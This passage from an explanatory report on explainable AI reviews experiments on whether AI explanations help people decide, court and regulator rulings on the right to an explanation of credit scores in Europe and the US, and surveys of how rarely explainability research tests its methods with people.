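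Cau and Spano's experiment suggests that the kind of explanation can affect people's decisions. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan requests. Feature attributions did not make people more accurate than other kinds of AI help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. But counterfactuals also made people follow the AI more, and the benefits appeared mainly when the AI was right, so they might not help a loan officer catch its mistakes.

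### When a simplified task misleads

Researchers often hope that results from prediction tests will also hold for decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the same photographs of meals for a prediction test and a real decision. A simulated AI, right 75 per cent of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate. Its explanations either showed four plates it had identified as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

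In the simplified task, 183 people learned how much fat each meal contained and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw its advice, and 65 saw the advice with each kind of explanation in turn.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
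| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake, with ingredient list | 41% | 48% |
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |

A designer who ran only the prediction test would have found no difference in accuracy between the two explanations, but in the real task people caught many more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. Asking real users which explanation they preferred would have been even more misleading, because most preferred and trusted the one with which they caught fewer mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

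They suggest that the difference comes from mental effort. People who have to predict an AI must study the explanation, while people judging a meal can ignore it and accept the advice. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, like the people in the prediction test. Having to talk probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. The experiments show that a designer can't assume the results of a prediction test will hold for real decisions, but they used only one task and one invented AI, so they don't show that prediction tests always mislead.

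Explanations helped overall in the real task. People were right 68 per cent of the time with advice alone and 74 per cent with explanations, though this only matched the AI's own accuracy.

### Reading, skimming and trusting

A study designed for another purpose provided direct evidence that people skip explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's advice, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 45 per cent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In one case, the explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those who received it missed it.

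That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. In that case, everyone's first choice already matched the AI's, so they had little reason to read further. People took almost twice as long over their final choice when the AI disagreed with them. Final choices made in under two seconds were right about 75 per cent of the time, so those who hurried weren't careless. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the advice to 72.3 per cent after it, close to the AI's 73 per cent. People could apparently get most of the benefit by glancing at the advice, but a glance will rarely reveal that the AI has used a bad criterion.

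Explanations can also affect how far people trust an AI. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reported two opposite effects among 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also thought the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with abandoning right answers more often. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them at random, so the causes are less certain than the correlations.

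More trust is not a good measure of an explanation's success. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found in an experiment that dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more willing to accept its correct advice but less likely to keep their own correct answers.

### What has reduced over-reliance

Some experiments have found that explanations improve people's decisions. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which clinicians who were given explanations did better overall at accepting the AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people who read radiology reports gave more accurate final answers when they had explanations. It is hard to work out why explanations succeed in some tasks and fail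 in others.

One promising idea is that an explanation is worth reading if it lets people check the AI's answer with much less effort than finding the answer themselves. For instance, checking whether a path drawn through a large maze crosses a wall is much easier than finding a path. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes and a simulated AI, and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made checking easier.

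The idea also fits what Bansal and colleagues' participants wrote about their strategies. Among those who mentioned using explanations, 17 per cent of the people judging reviews said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with only 2 per cent of those answering law questions. Checking an argument about a hard logic question can take almost as much work as answering the question. At the bank, the statement "one missed payment last year" is easy to check against the applicant's file, but an attribution of +0.5 for missed payments is hard to check because nothing in the file shows whether the model gave them the right weight.

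Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to their own answer first. According to Spillner and colleagues, a later experiment found that several designs that force people to think, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people liked the designs less.

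Deciding first takes longer, however, and in another experiment it made people less likely to agree with the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong. It also doesn't guarantee that people read explanations. Spillner and colleagues' participants all decided first, and most still missed the hidden instruction.

People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment had about 30 cases, no practice round and no feedback on whether people's answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a group that received such feedback.

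When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 on the same scale. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the margin of error included zero. Feedback made no clear difference for people without explanations. One interpretation is that explanations become useful once people can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

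Berger and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and the result for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 measurements. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that explanations help. Bansal and colleagues told people after every review whether they were right, and explanations still helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified biological species with an AI's help. Explanations made them copy its wrong answers more often, and after working with the AI they were not significantly better at identifying species on their own.

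Feedback is also hard to provide in many real jobs. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank could let officers practise on old loans, but those records would include only people it had approved.

### Good decisions and understanding can come apart

An explanation can improve people's decisions without teaching them the AI's criteria. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) tested this with a system that answered questions about activities in videos. Accurate explanations helped people do the task better, but people who saw explanations did not predict the system's answers significantly better than people who saw none. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in prediction. Still, the explanations may have helped people judge particular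 answers without showing them how the system worked in general.

Explanations can also help by drawing attention to useful parts of the input. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with reviews, about three in ten of the people who mentioned using the highlights said they helped them read faster. When an AI is right far more often than its users, even an empty explanation that persuades them to follow it will improve their decisions. For example, a letter that gave false reasons for the bank's advice could make a poor loan officer more accurate.

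Conversely, people who understand a model may not make better decisions. In the house-price experiments, the people who best predicted the formula's prices were more easily misled when it gave an inflated price. Understanding the model helps a loan officer only if the officer also knows something about borrowers that isn't in the model, and has the time and authority to act on it.

The refused applicant needs to know what the decision depended on, even if it was correct and no explanation would have changed it. The officer's accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of how well an explanation serves her.

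## Explanations in deployed systems and in law

Outside the laboratory, a refused loan applicant gets whatever explanation the bank chooses or has to send her, and no researcher measures what she has understood. If she finds the explanation inadequate, she has to convince a regulator or a judge that the bank owes her a fuller one.

Explanations in deployed systems have often gone to people other than those the outputs affect. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations and found that most of the explanations in use went to engineers looking for faults in their own models. The interviews are now old, and like questionnaires of practitioners, they recorded what staff said about their work rather than what customers received.

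Professionals who work with an AI may not get reasons either. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues, 2022) is a study of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' own judgments, and the tools gave no reasons. Radiologists in one department worked out their own ways of checking the results and regularly took them into account. Those in the other two left the results out of their decisions. The study can't show whether explanations would have helped, because the tools offered none.

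### A phone contract for €10 a month

Europe's leading case on what a company must explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough.

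The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows them, for example with the person's consent, that person can usually express a view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

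The company had provided her with only a score and a statement that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not tell from this how the company had arrived at its forecast.

The information also contradicted the refusal, since it showed that CK had very good credit. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that handled the next stage, thought it highly likely that what the company had said was untrue. CK could see that something was wrong with her explanation, but most unfaithful explanations are plausible, like the loan applicant's letter, which gave her short time in her job as the reason.

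CK had won, but the company sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined because it thought the company had already provided enough information. CK challenged the city before the Vienna court. The court had to specify exactly what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert to advise.

The expert wanted CK to have the data about her that the company had used, the formula, the value assigned to each item, and the ranges within which different answers earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This list would help check whether the formula was real, because it is much harder to invent a formula that fits a year's worth of scores than one that fits a single score. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice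 whether EU law required this much disclosure.

### What the Court required

The Court answered on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and how. The word "actually" rules out a justification that merely sounds reasonable. The Court added that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. People can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't know the reasons for them.

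The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain. According to the Court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Sending CK the formula the expert wanted would therefore not have been enough by itself. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation.

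The Court also held that if the phone operator had received a different profile from the one CK was shown, she was entitled to see the real one and to have the difference explained.

Austrian law normally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule, because a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

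This partly solves the problem that users cannot check whether an explanation is faithful. CK may never see the formula, but an official who has it can run it on her data. But a company could avoid this check by sending a consistent but false explanation and not claiming that anything is secret. Regulators can still demand the information, but they would need a reason to look. CK had one only because her explanation was obviously inconsistent.

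According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Its interpretation also binds other courts that face a similar question.

### The energy contract and the 85.96 per cent score

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that an explanation had to address the individual's case, and that breaches could lead to fines.

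Later that year, the authority applied this standard to the case of a man who had tried to switch energy supplier. He received two emails within one minute, one welcoming him as a customer and the other refusing him because of his credit rating (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The supplier handled up to 10,000 applications a month and said that people could not assess them all. It had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The agency argued that it had only supplied information and that the supplier had made the decision. The supplier argued that the refusal was not serious enough for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to apply.

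The authority rejected both arguments and ordered both companies to explain within four weeks which of his data the score used, the mathematical and statistical principles behind it, how important each input was, and how the score could affect a contract. The explanations had to be in terms that an average person could understand.

A German court went into still more detail in November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports the case of a man who applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, had no record of missed payments but gave him a score of 85.96 per cent. The bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and turned him down. SCHUFA sent him a general list of the types of data it uses but refused to reveal its calculations.

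The administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, must rank the factors in the plaintiff's credit score by influence, starting with the largest, and explain how changes to his data would alter the score. SCHUFA may keep its formula and its statistical comparison groups secret. The court gave permission to appeal the ruling.

The state's data protection commissioner had decided in 2020 that SCHUFA's general list was sufficient, and the city of Vienna had likewise accepted what CK received. In both cases, officials and judges applied the same law to the same information but disagreed about whether it explained anything. The ruling in the German case came more than seven years after the applicant was refused.

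In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court limited the right to an explanation of the logic to people subject to a specific automated decision that seriously affected them (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The case concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments, but the lower court had not established whether it had refused him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the possibility of a refusal was not enough to establish the right.

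That could be difficult for a customer to prove, since the company knows much more about how it made the decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), a German regional court made one part of the proof easier by presuming that a business which pays for credit scores relies heavily on them, unless someone shows otherwise.

### Which criteria a refused customer can learn

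The three European decisions differ on which of the four meanings of "criteria" an explanation must cover.

| Meaning of "criteria" | Court of Justice of the European Union, phone contract | Datenschutzbehörde, energy contract | Wiesbaden court, as reported by PPC Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs counted | Required | Required | Required |
| How much each counted | Must explain how the data were used; weights not mentioned | Importance and influence of each input | Factors ranked by influence |
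| The rule itself | Principles required; a complex formula is not enough | Mathematical and statistical principles | Formula may stay secret |
| What change would have reversed the result | May be a sufficient explanation | Not listed | Effect of changes on the score |

The Court of Justice's suggestion about counterfactuals suits the loan applicant if she wants to apply again. The bank could tell her that it would have approved her with debt payments of 34 per cent of income instead of 40. But the GDPR entitles her to an explanation mainly so that she can contest the decision, and the bank might choose a counterfactual that doesn't help her do that. Suppose her missed payment was another bank's mistake. A clean record would also have got her the loan, but an explanation about her debts gives her no reason to check her record. To find the error, she needs at least the list of inputs and the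 values the bank used for her.

Counterfactuals are also harder to provide when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. A credit agency can tell a customer what would have raised her score by 20 points, but only the phone company making the decision knows whether that would have been enough.

SCHUFA has replaced its score with a simpler one. The regional newspaper Hallo Wochenende reported that from 17 March 2026 a single score would replace six versions for different industries. The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria. The old scores used about 100, or over 250 according to PPC Land. Consumers can add up the published points themselves, as with the bank's invented points card. This is a large-scale example of replacing a black box with an interpretable model instead of explaining it.

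An explanation of the new score still covers only SCHUFA's part of a refusal, because a lender can set its own limit or combine the score with other information. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, people can ask for a human review and contest the decision when a score is decisive for a contract. The report also describes a new section of Germany's data protection act, due to apply from November 2026, as the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring.

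### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

If a loan officer seriously considers the model's estimate together with other evidence, the decision is no longer fully automated, and the applicant may have no right under the GDPR to learn about the model's logic. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, covers this situation.

The EU AI Act's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* lets people ask an organisation that based a decision on the output of a high-risk system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act counts most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

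Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more decisions than the GDPR does but may require less detail. A bank might reply that the model estimated an 18 per cent risk, that its limit is 15 per cent, and that an officer saw no reason to make an exception. This reply gives the model's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but none of the inputs behind the 18 per cent. Courts will have to decide whether the "main elements" include how the model produced its estimate. If they do, a bank that rents its model will need that information from the supplier, because Article 86 makes the bank responsible for the explanation.

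The start date of Article 86 is also not entirely clear. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that, shortly before then, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services, including credit, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general date did not change, and Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act.

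On paper, people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026. But the postponed part of the AI Act includes the article that determines which systems count as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to them. An applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. Until a court or an official guideline settles the point, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

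### American refusal letters

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* explains that the lender's statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so American applicants avoid the dispute over what counts as an automated decision.

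The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The letter that cited the loan applicant's short time in her job would be illegal, since the formula never used that fact. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. So the applicant could receive a letter listing only "debt payments, missed payments, length of credit history". She would learn which inputs mattered most, but not their weights, the rule or what to change.

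Lenders also have some freedom in picking the main reasons, because the commentary allows them to compare an applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. If the bank compares her with its typical borrower, her debt is the main reason. Suppose that, on average, people who only just passed earn the same as she does, spend 38 per cent of their income on debts, and have 0.6 missed payments and three years of credit. Compared with them, her missed payment adds 0.2 to the log-odds, her shorter credit history 0.1 and her debts 0.08, so the missed payment comes first and debt third. A letter based on either comparison would be faithful to the formula and, as far as the commentary goes, acceptable.

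The CFPB (2022), the federal agency that oversees consumer finance, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit even if they use complex algorithms. In a second notice, in 2023, it warned them not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. The agency withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of others (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This did not repeal the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, so American lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official advice on how to do so when the model is a black box.

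### Instructions for organisations in the UK

Most of these rules describe what the customer should receive and leave the organisation to work out how to provide it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tried to set out the steps in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre. The guidance is not binding, and the regulator put it under review after Parliament changed the law on data use in June 2025.

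It describes six kinds of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language, and a data explanation lists the information used to make it. The others cover who is responsible and can review the decision, how the organisation checked for unfairness, how well the system performs, and what effects it may have on people. An organisation chooses which to put first according to the setting, the stakes, the type of data, how urgent the decision is and who will read the explanation.

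The guidance helps the loan applicant because it tells the bank to consider who will read its explanations before it builds the system, when it can still choose a model it can explain. It also advises organisations to use a black box only after considering the risks and adding tools to interpret it, a milder version of Rudin's proposal. But only the rationale and data explanations would tell her about the criteria. A bank could give her an honest account of its fairness checks, accuracy and complaints procedure without explaining why it refused her.

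### What complaints and fines can show

Regulators' files are useful evidence because they record what companies sent to real customers. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), an interim report from Hamburg's data protection authority, describes a financial company that automatically rejected several people's credit card applications despite their good credit. When the applicants asked why, the company did not give them adequate information. It accepted a fine of €492,000, which the authority had reduced substantially because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process.

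Such files show what a company delivered, who contested it and what an authority accepted. They can also show that contesting a decision is worthwhile. After the Austrian energy customer complained, the supplier offered him a different tariff in January 2024, though by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. The next month he threatened to sue KSV1870 over any incorrect data, and the agency manually checked his score and gave him a better one. He achieved this without an adequate explanation, so the episode isn't evidence that explanations are useful.

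It is much harder to learn from these cases how most customers fare, because they involve people who were persistent enough to complain, sometimes for years. They exclude satisfied customers and people who believed a false explanation. A bank could receive few complaints because it explains its decisions well or because its letters are merely convincing.

The files also don't show whether anyone understood the explanations that authorities approved. The Datenschutzbehörde requires an explanation that an average person can follow, but an official who finds a letter clear is judging other people's understanding, and in the experiments on prediction, people often misjudged even their own. Because each customer received only one explanation, the files also don't show whether a different one would have worked better. A lender could find out by randomly sending each refused applicant one of two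 versions of its letter, then asking which facts the lender had used and what would have changed the result.

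## Surveys of research and of practitioners

Few papers on explainable AI report any test with people, let alone with people like the refused loan applicant. Several teams have tried to measure how few, and others have asked people who use explanations how they check them. These surveys are evidence of what people do and think, but they cannot show whether an explanation works, because an untested method may be good and a popular one may mislead its users.

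### Counting tests with people

The largest count is by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, for "XAI" and phrases such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning". After excluding review articles, workshop papers and papers not written in English, they had 18,254 papers from the past decade.

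A second search picked out the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts also contained a term suggesting that people had taken part, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three members of the team scored each paper. They judged 16 off topic and found that 109 had not tested their explanations with people. The other 128 had, which is 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254. Suh says in an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that the team had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

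Some of the 109 papers claimed their systems were explainable by design and so needed no test. That is risky, because even a readable formula can be hard to use, as in the house-price experiments. Other papers used data from people to train a system, or compared its explanations with human-supplied labels, but never checked whether anyone understood the result.

Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students, even for systems meant for doctors or pilots. According to Suh and colleagues, many papers asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with obvious mistakes in grammar or logic. Such tests measure plausibility, so fewer than 128 papers tested understanding.

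### Why 0.7 per cent is probably too low

The second search looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The terms did not include "user study", "survey" or "participants", so the search would miss an abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants" unless another phrase in it matched. It would also miss any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

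Other reviews suggest that Suh and colleagues' survey missed many papers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, almost two thirds of Suh and colleagues' total across all fields. Suh and colleagues themselves cite three reviews that counted how many papers tested with users: one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, eight of 25 papers on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and none of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop.

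Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search was wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would include a test with people. The arithmetic is right, but nothing in their method limits the error to a factor of ten. If the true share were 20 per cent, their figure would be too low by a factor of almost thirty. They scored only the 253 papers that passed the second search, so they don't know how many of the other 18,001 included such a test. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of those would have given a much better estimate.

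Some of the 18,254 papers did not need a test with users. For example, a chemist might use an explanation to look for a new pattern in data, and other chemists can check the pattern directly. Suh and colleagues accept this exception but think such papers are a small minority.

### What machine-learning papers claim

In *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed.

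| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Tests whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Proposes a new way of measuring explanations | 17% |
| Gives a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |
| Simulates a user study | 4% |

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions about particular papers themselves, and their answers matched the model's on 22 (88 per cent). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. Mistakes matter most for the rarer claims, because a coder who wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten would report user studies in about 10 per cent of papers even if there were none. The model probably didn't make that many mistakes about user studies, because they are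 fairly easy to recognise and it didn't produce false positives at that rate on every question. When asked about speech recognition, it answered "yes" for under 1 per cent of papers.

The 56 per cent figure for faithfulness is harder to interpret. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the model recorded the papers' claims without judging whether their tests were sound. The figure may therefore include many unreliable tests.

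About half of the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, but only 16 per cent were mainly about models other than neural networks. Most of the "interpretable" models must therefore have been neural networks, and the researchers' idea of interpretability was probably closer to DARPA's deep explanation than to readable rules such as a points card.

### Why the two counts differ

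The figures of 0.7 and 11 per cent are shares of different sets of papers, so they do not contradict each other. Suh and colleagues drew on every field in the database. Their set would include an engineering paper that used SHAP to rank the causes of cracks in bridges, if its abstract mentioned explainable AI. Moshkovitz and colleagues included only papers mainly about explainability that a selective conference had accepted.

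The teams also counted differently. Suh and colleagues counted a paper only if its title or abstract contained one of their phrases and a human reader then confirmed the test. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted a paper if a language model found that it claimed to have run a user study. Their 11 per cent of 617 papers is nearly 70. Three conferences are unlikely to have produced over half as many user studies in about two years as the whole database did in a decade, so the figure is further evidence that the keyword search missed many.

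The share varies among conferences too. In 2025, Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to smaller sets of papers from two other conferences, and the model found user studies in 19 per cent of the computer-vision papers and 20 per cent of the language-processing papers. They did not count papers from conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. No single figure therefore describes the whole field, but papers that tested with people were a minority in all these counts.

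Both percentages also count papers rather than methods. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on students when they introduced it, and Hase and Bansal tested it again four years later. A method introduced without a user study may get one in a later paper, though this is more likely for famous methods than for the hundreds that few people use. A bank therefore can't tell from either percentage whether anyone has tested the explanations it sends out.

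### What researchers measure instead

In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed papers on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films or products. These systems often come with explanations, for example that a film resembles one the user liked. CSET divided the tests in these papers into tests of correctness, which check whether a system meets the researchers' own specifications, and tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. Tests of correctness were far more common.

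"Correctness" is broader here than faithfulness. Suppose a bank's developers require every refusal letter to give three reasons in under 50 words. A test of correctness could check whether the letters do so, while a test of effectiveness would check whether applicants can use them. A system can pass the first test and fail the second, so developers who ran only the first would miss the failure.

CSET found five kinds of evaluation: case studies, comparisons with other systems, adjustments to a system's settings, surveys, and trials in operation. It also found that papers described explainability in different ways and did not clearly distinguish it from interpretability. CSET warns that these results may not hold outside recommendation systems, but *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies from various fields, similarly concludes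 that evaluation is still mostly technical and pays too little attention to users.

Even researchers who want to evaluate an explanation thoroughly have to choose which of many properties to measure. Timo Speith, a researcher at the University of Bayreuth, reviewed 160 publications that classify evaluation methods and found nearly 250 proposed properties. He presented these results, which he called preliminary, in a talk summarised in Stumpf, Teso and Daly's *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar.

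There is less variety than the number suggests, because many of the terms overlap or are synonyms, such as "fidelity" and "faithfulness". Researchers also use one word for different things. Speith points out that "understanding" can refer to the explanation, the output or the model. The applicant might understand a letter attributing her refusal to her short time in her job, and still understand nothing about the model used to make the decision. Two studies could therefore both report that an explanation improved understanding but have measured different things.

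### What people who use explanations report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to people with experience of explainability methods, asking them to describe a recent project. Srinivas (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the team had seen few papers on practical uses and wondered whether successful uses were hidden inside companies. The main results cover the 34 respondents who had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

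| How they checked that explanations were correct | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 38.2% |
| Used a clear quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check and were unsure | 8.8% |

Among the difficulties reported, 44.1 per cent of respondents said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. Yet 44.1 per cent said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32.4 per cent said they had helped moderately.

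These answers are compatible, since an explanation can give developers a useful clue even if they have no general way to check it. But some of the satisfaction may be misplaced. The most common check is to compare an explanation with expert knowledge, which tests whether it is plausible. Doctors who applied this check to the pneumonia model would have rejected a faithful explanation that included the asthma rule, and might have accepted an unfaithful one that left it out. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

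The respondents also chose methods for reasons that had little to do with how well they worked. Just over half chose one because it was easy to use or well documented and 47.1 per cent because it was popular, while 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research. Feature attribution was the most common type of method, used by 70.6 per cent of respondents, but only 18 per cent of the conference papers were mainly about it, compared with 31 per cent for concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders. Newer research may have little to offer people who still mostly use the older methods, or it may not have reached them yet.

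Each of the 34 respondents accounts for almost 3 percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that 70.6 per cent of them worked at universities and 17.6 per cent, or six people, in industry. Six people are too few to settle whether companies have unpublished successes. Nine further respondents used only interpretable models, and seven of them said these had helped significantly. This is a higher share than among users of post-hoc methods, but people who can use an interpretable model may have easier problems.

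The Bank of England and the UK's financial regulator surveyed a much larger group, 118 firms, for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms already using AI, 81 per cent applied some explainability method. The most popular were rankings of feature importance, at 72 per cent, and Shapley values, at 64 per cent. More than half of firms used three or more methods, which may well disagree. The published results don't include what firms do when their methods disagree, or whether customers see the explanations.

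Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46 per cent said they only partly understood their AI technologies, while 34 per cent said they understood them completely. Some of the 81 per cent that apply explainability methods must therefore still only partly understand what they are using. The Bank of England attributes the lack of understanding largely to models from outside suppliers.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the next edition of the survey, puts outside suppliers' share of AI systems at 39 per cent, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although the regulators warn that different firms took part. Limited transparency constrained the use of such systems for 34 per cent of respondents. Loan officers at these firms, and their colleagues, may be unable to explain why a loan was refused.

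For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers interviewed practitioners who work with language software, along with academics, about how they use explanations. The interviews pointed to a need for new ways to evaluate explanations and for explanations suited to the different groups who receive them.

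## Attempts to agree on one evaluation method

Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation if one asks users whether they like it and the other asks them to predict what the model will do. A common evaluation method would make such results comparable. DARPA made the largest attempt to establish one in its 2017 to 2021 programme, which was meant to test many teams' systems on the same problems.

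### DARPA's plan

The US Naval Research Laboratory was to be the independent evaluator. Eleven teams would build explainable systems and spend the first 18 months demonstrating them on problems of their own choice. For the remaining 30 months, every team would work on one of two common problems set by the evaluator. In one, an intelligence analyst uses an AI's recommendations to find items of interest in large amounts of video, images and text, and must reject the false alarms. In the other, an operator reviews what an autonomous system, such as a drone, did on simulated missions and decides which tasks to give it next.

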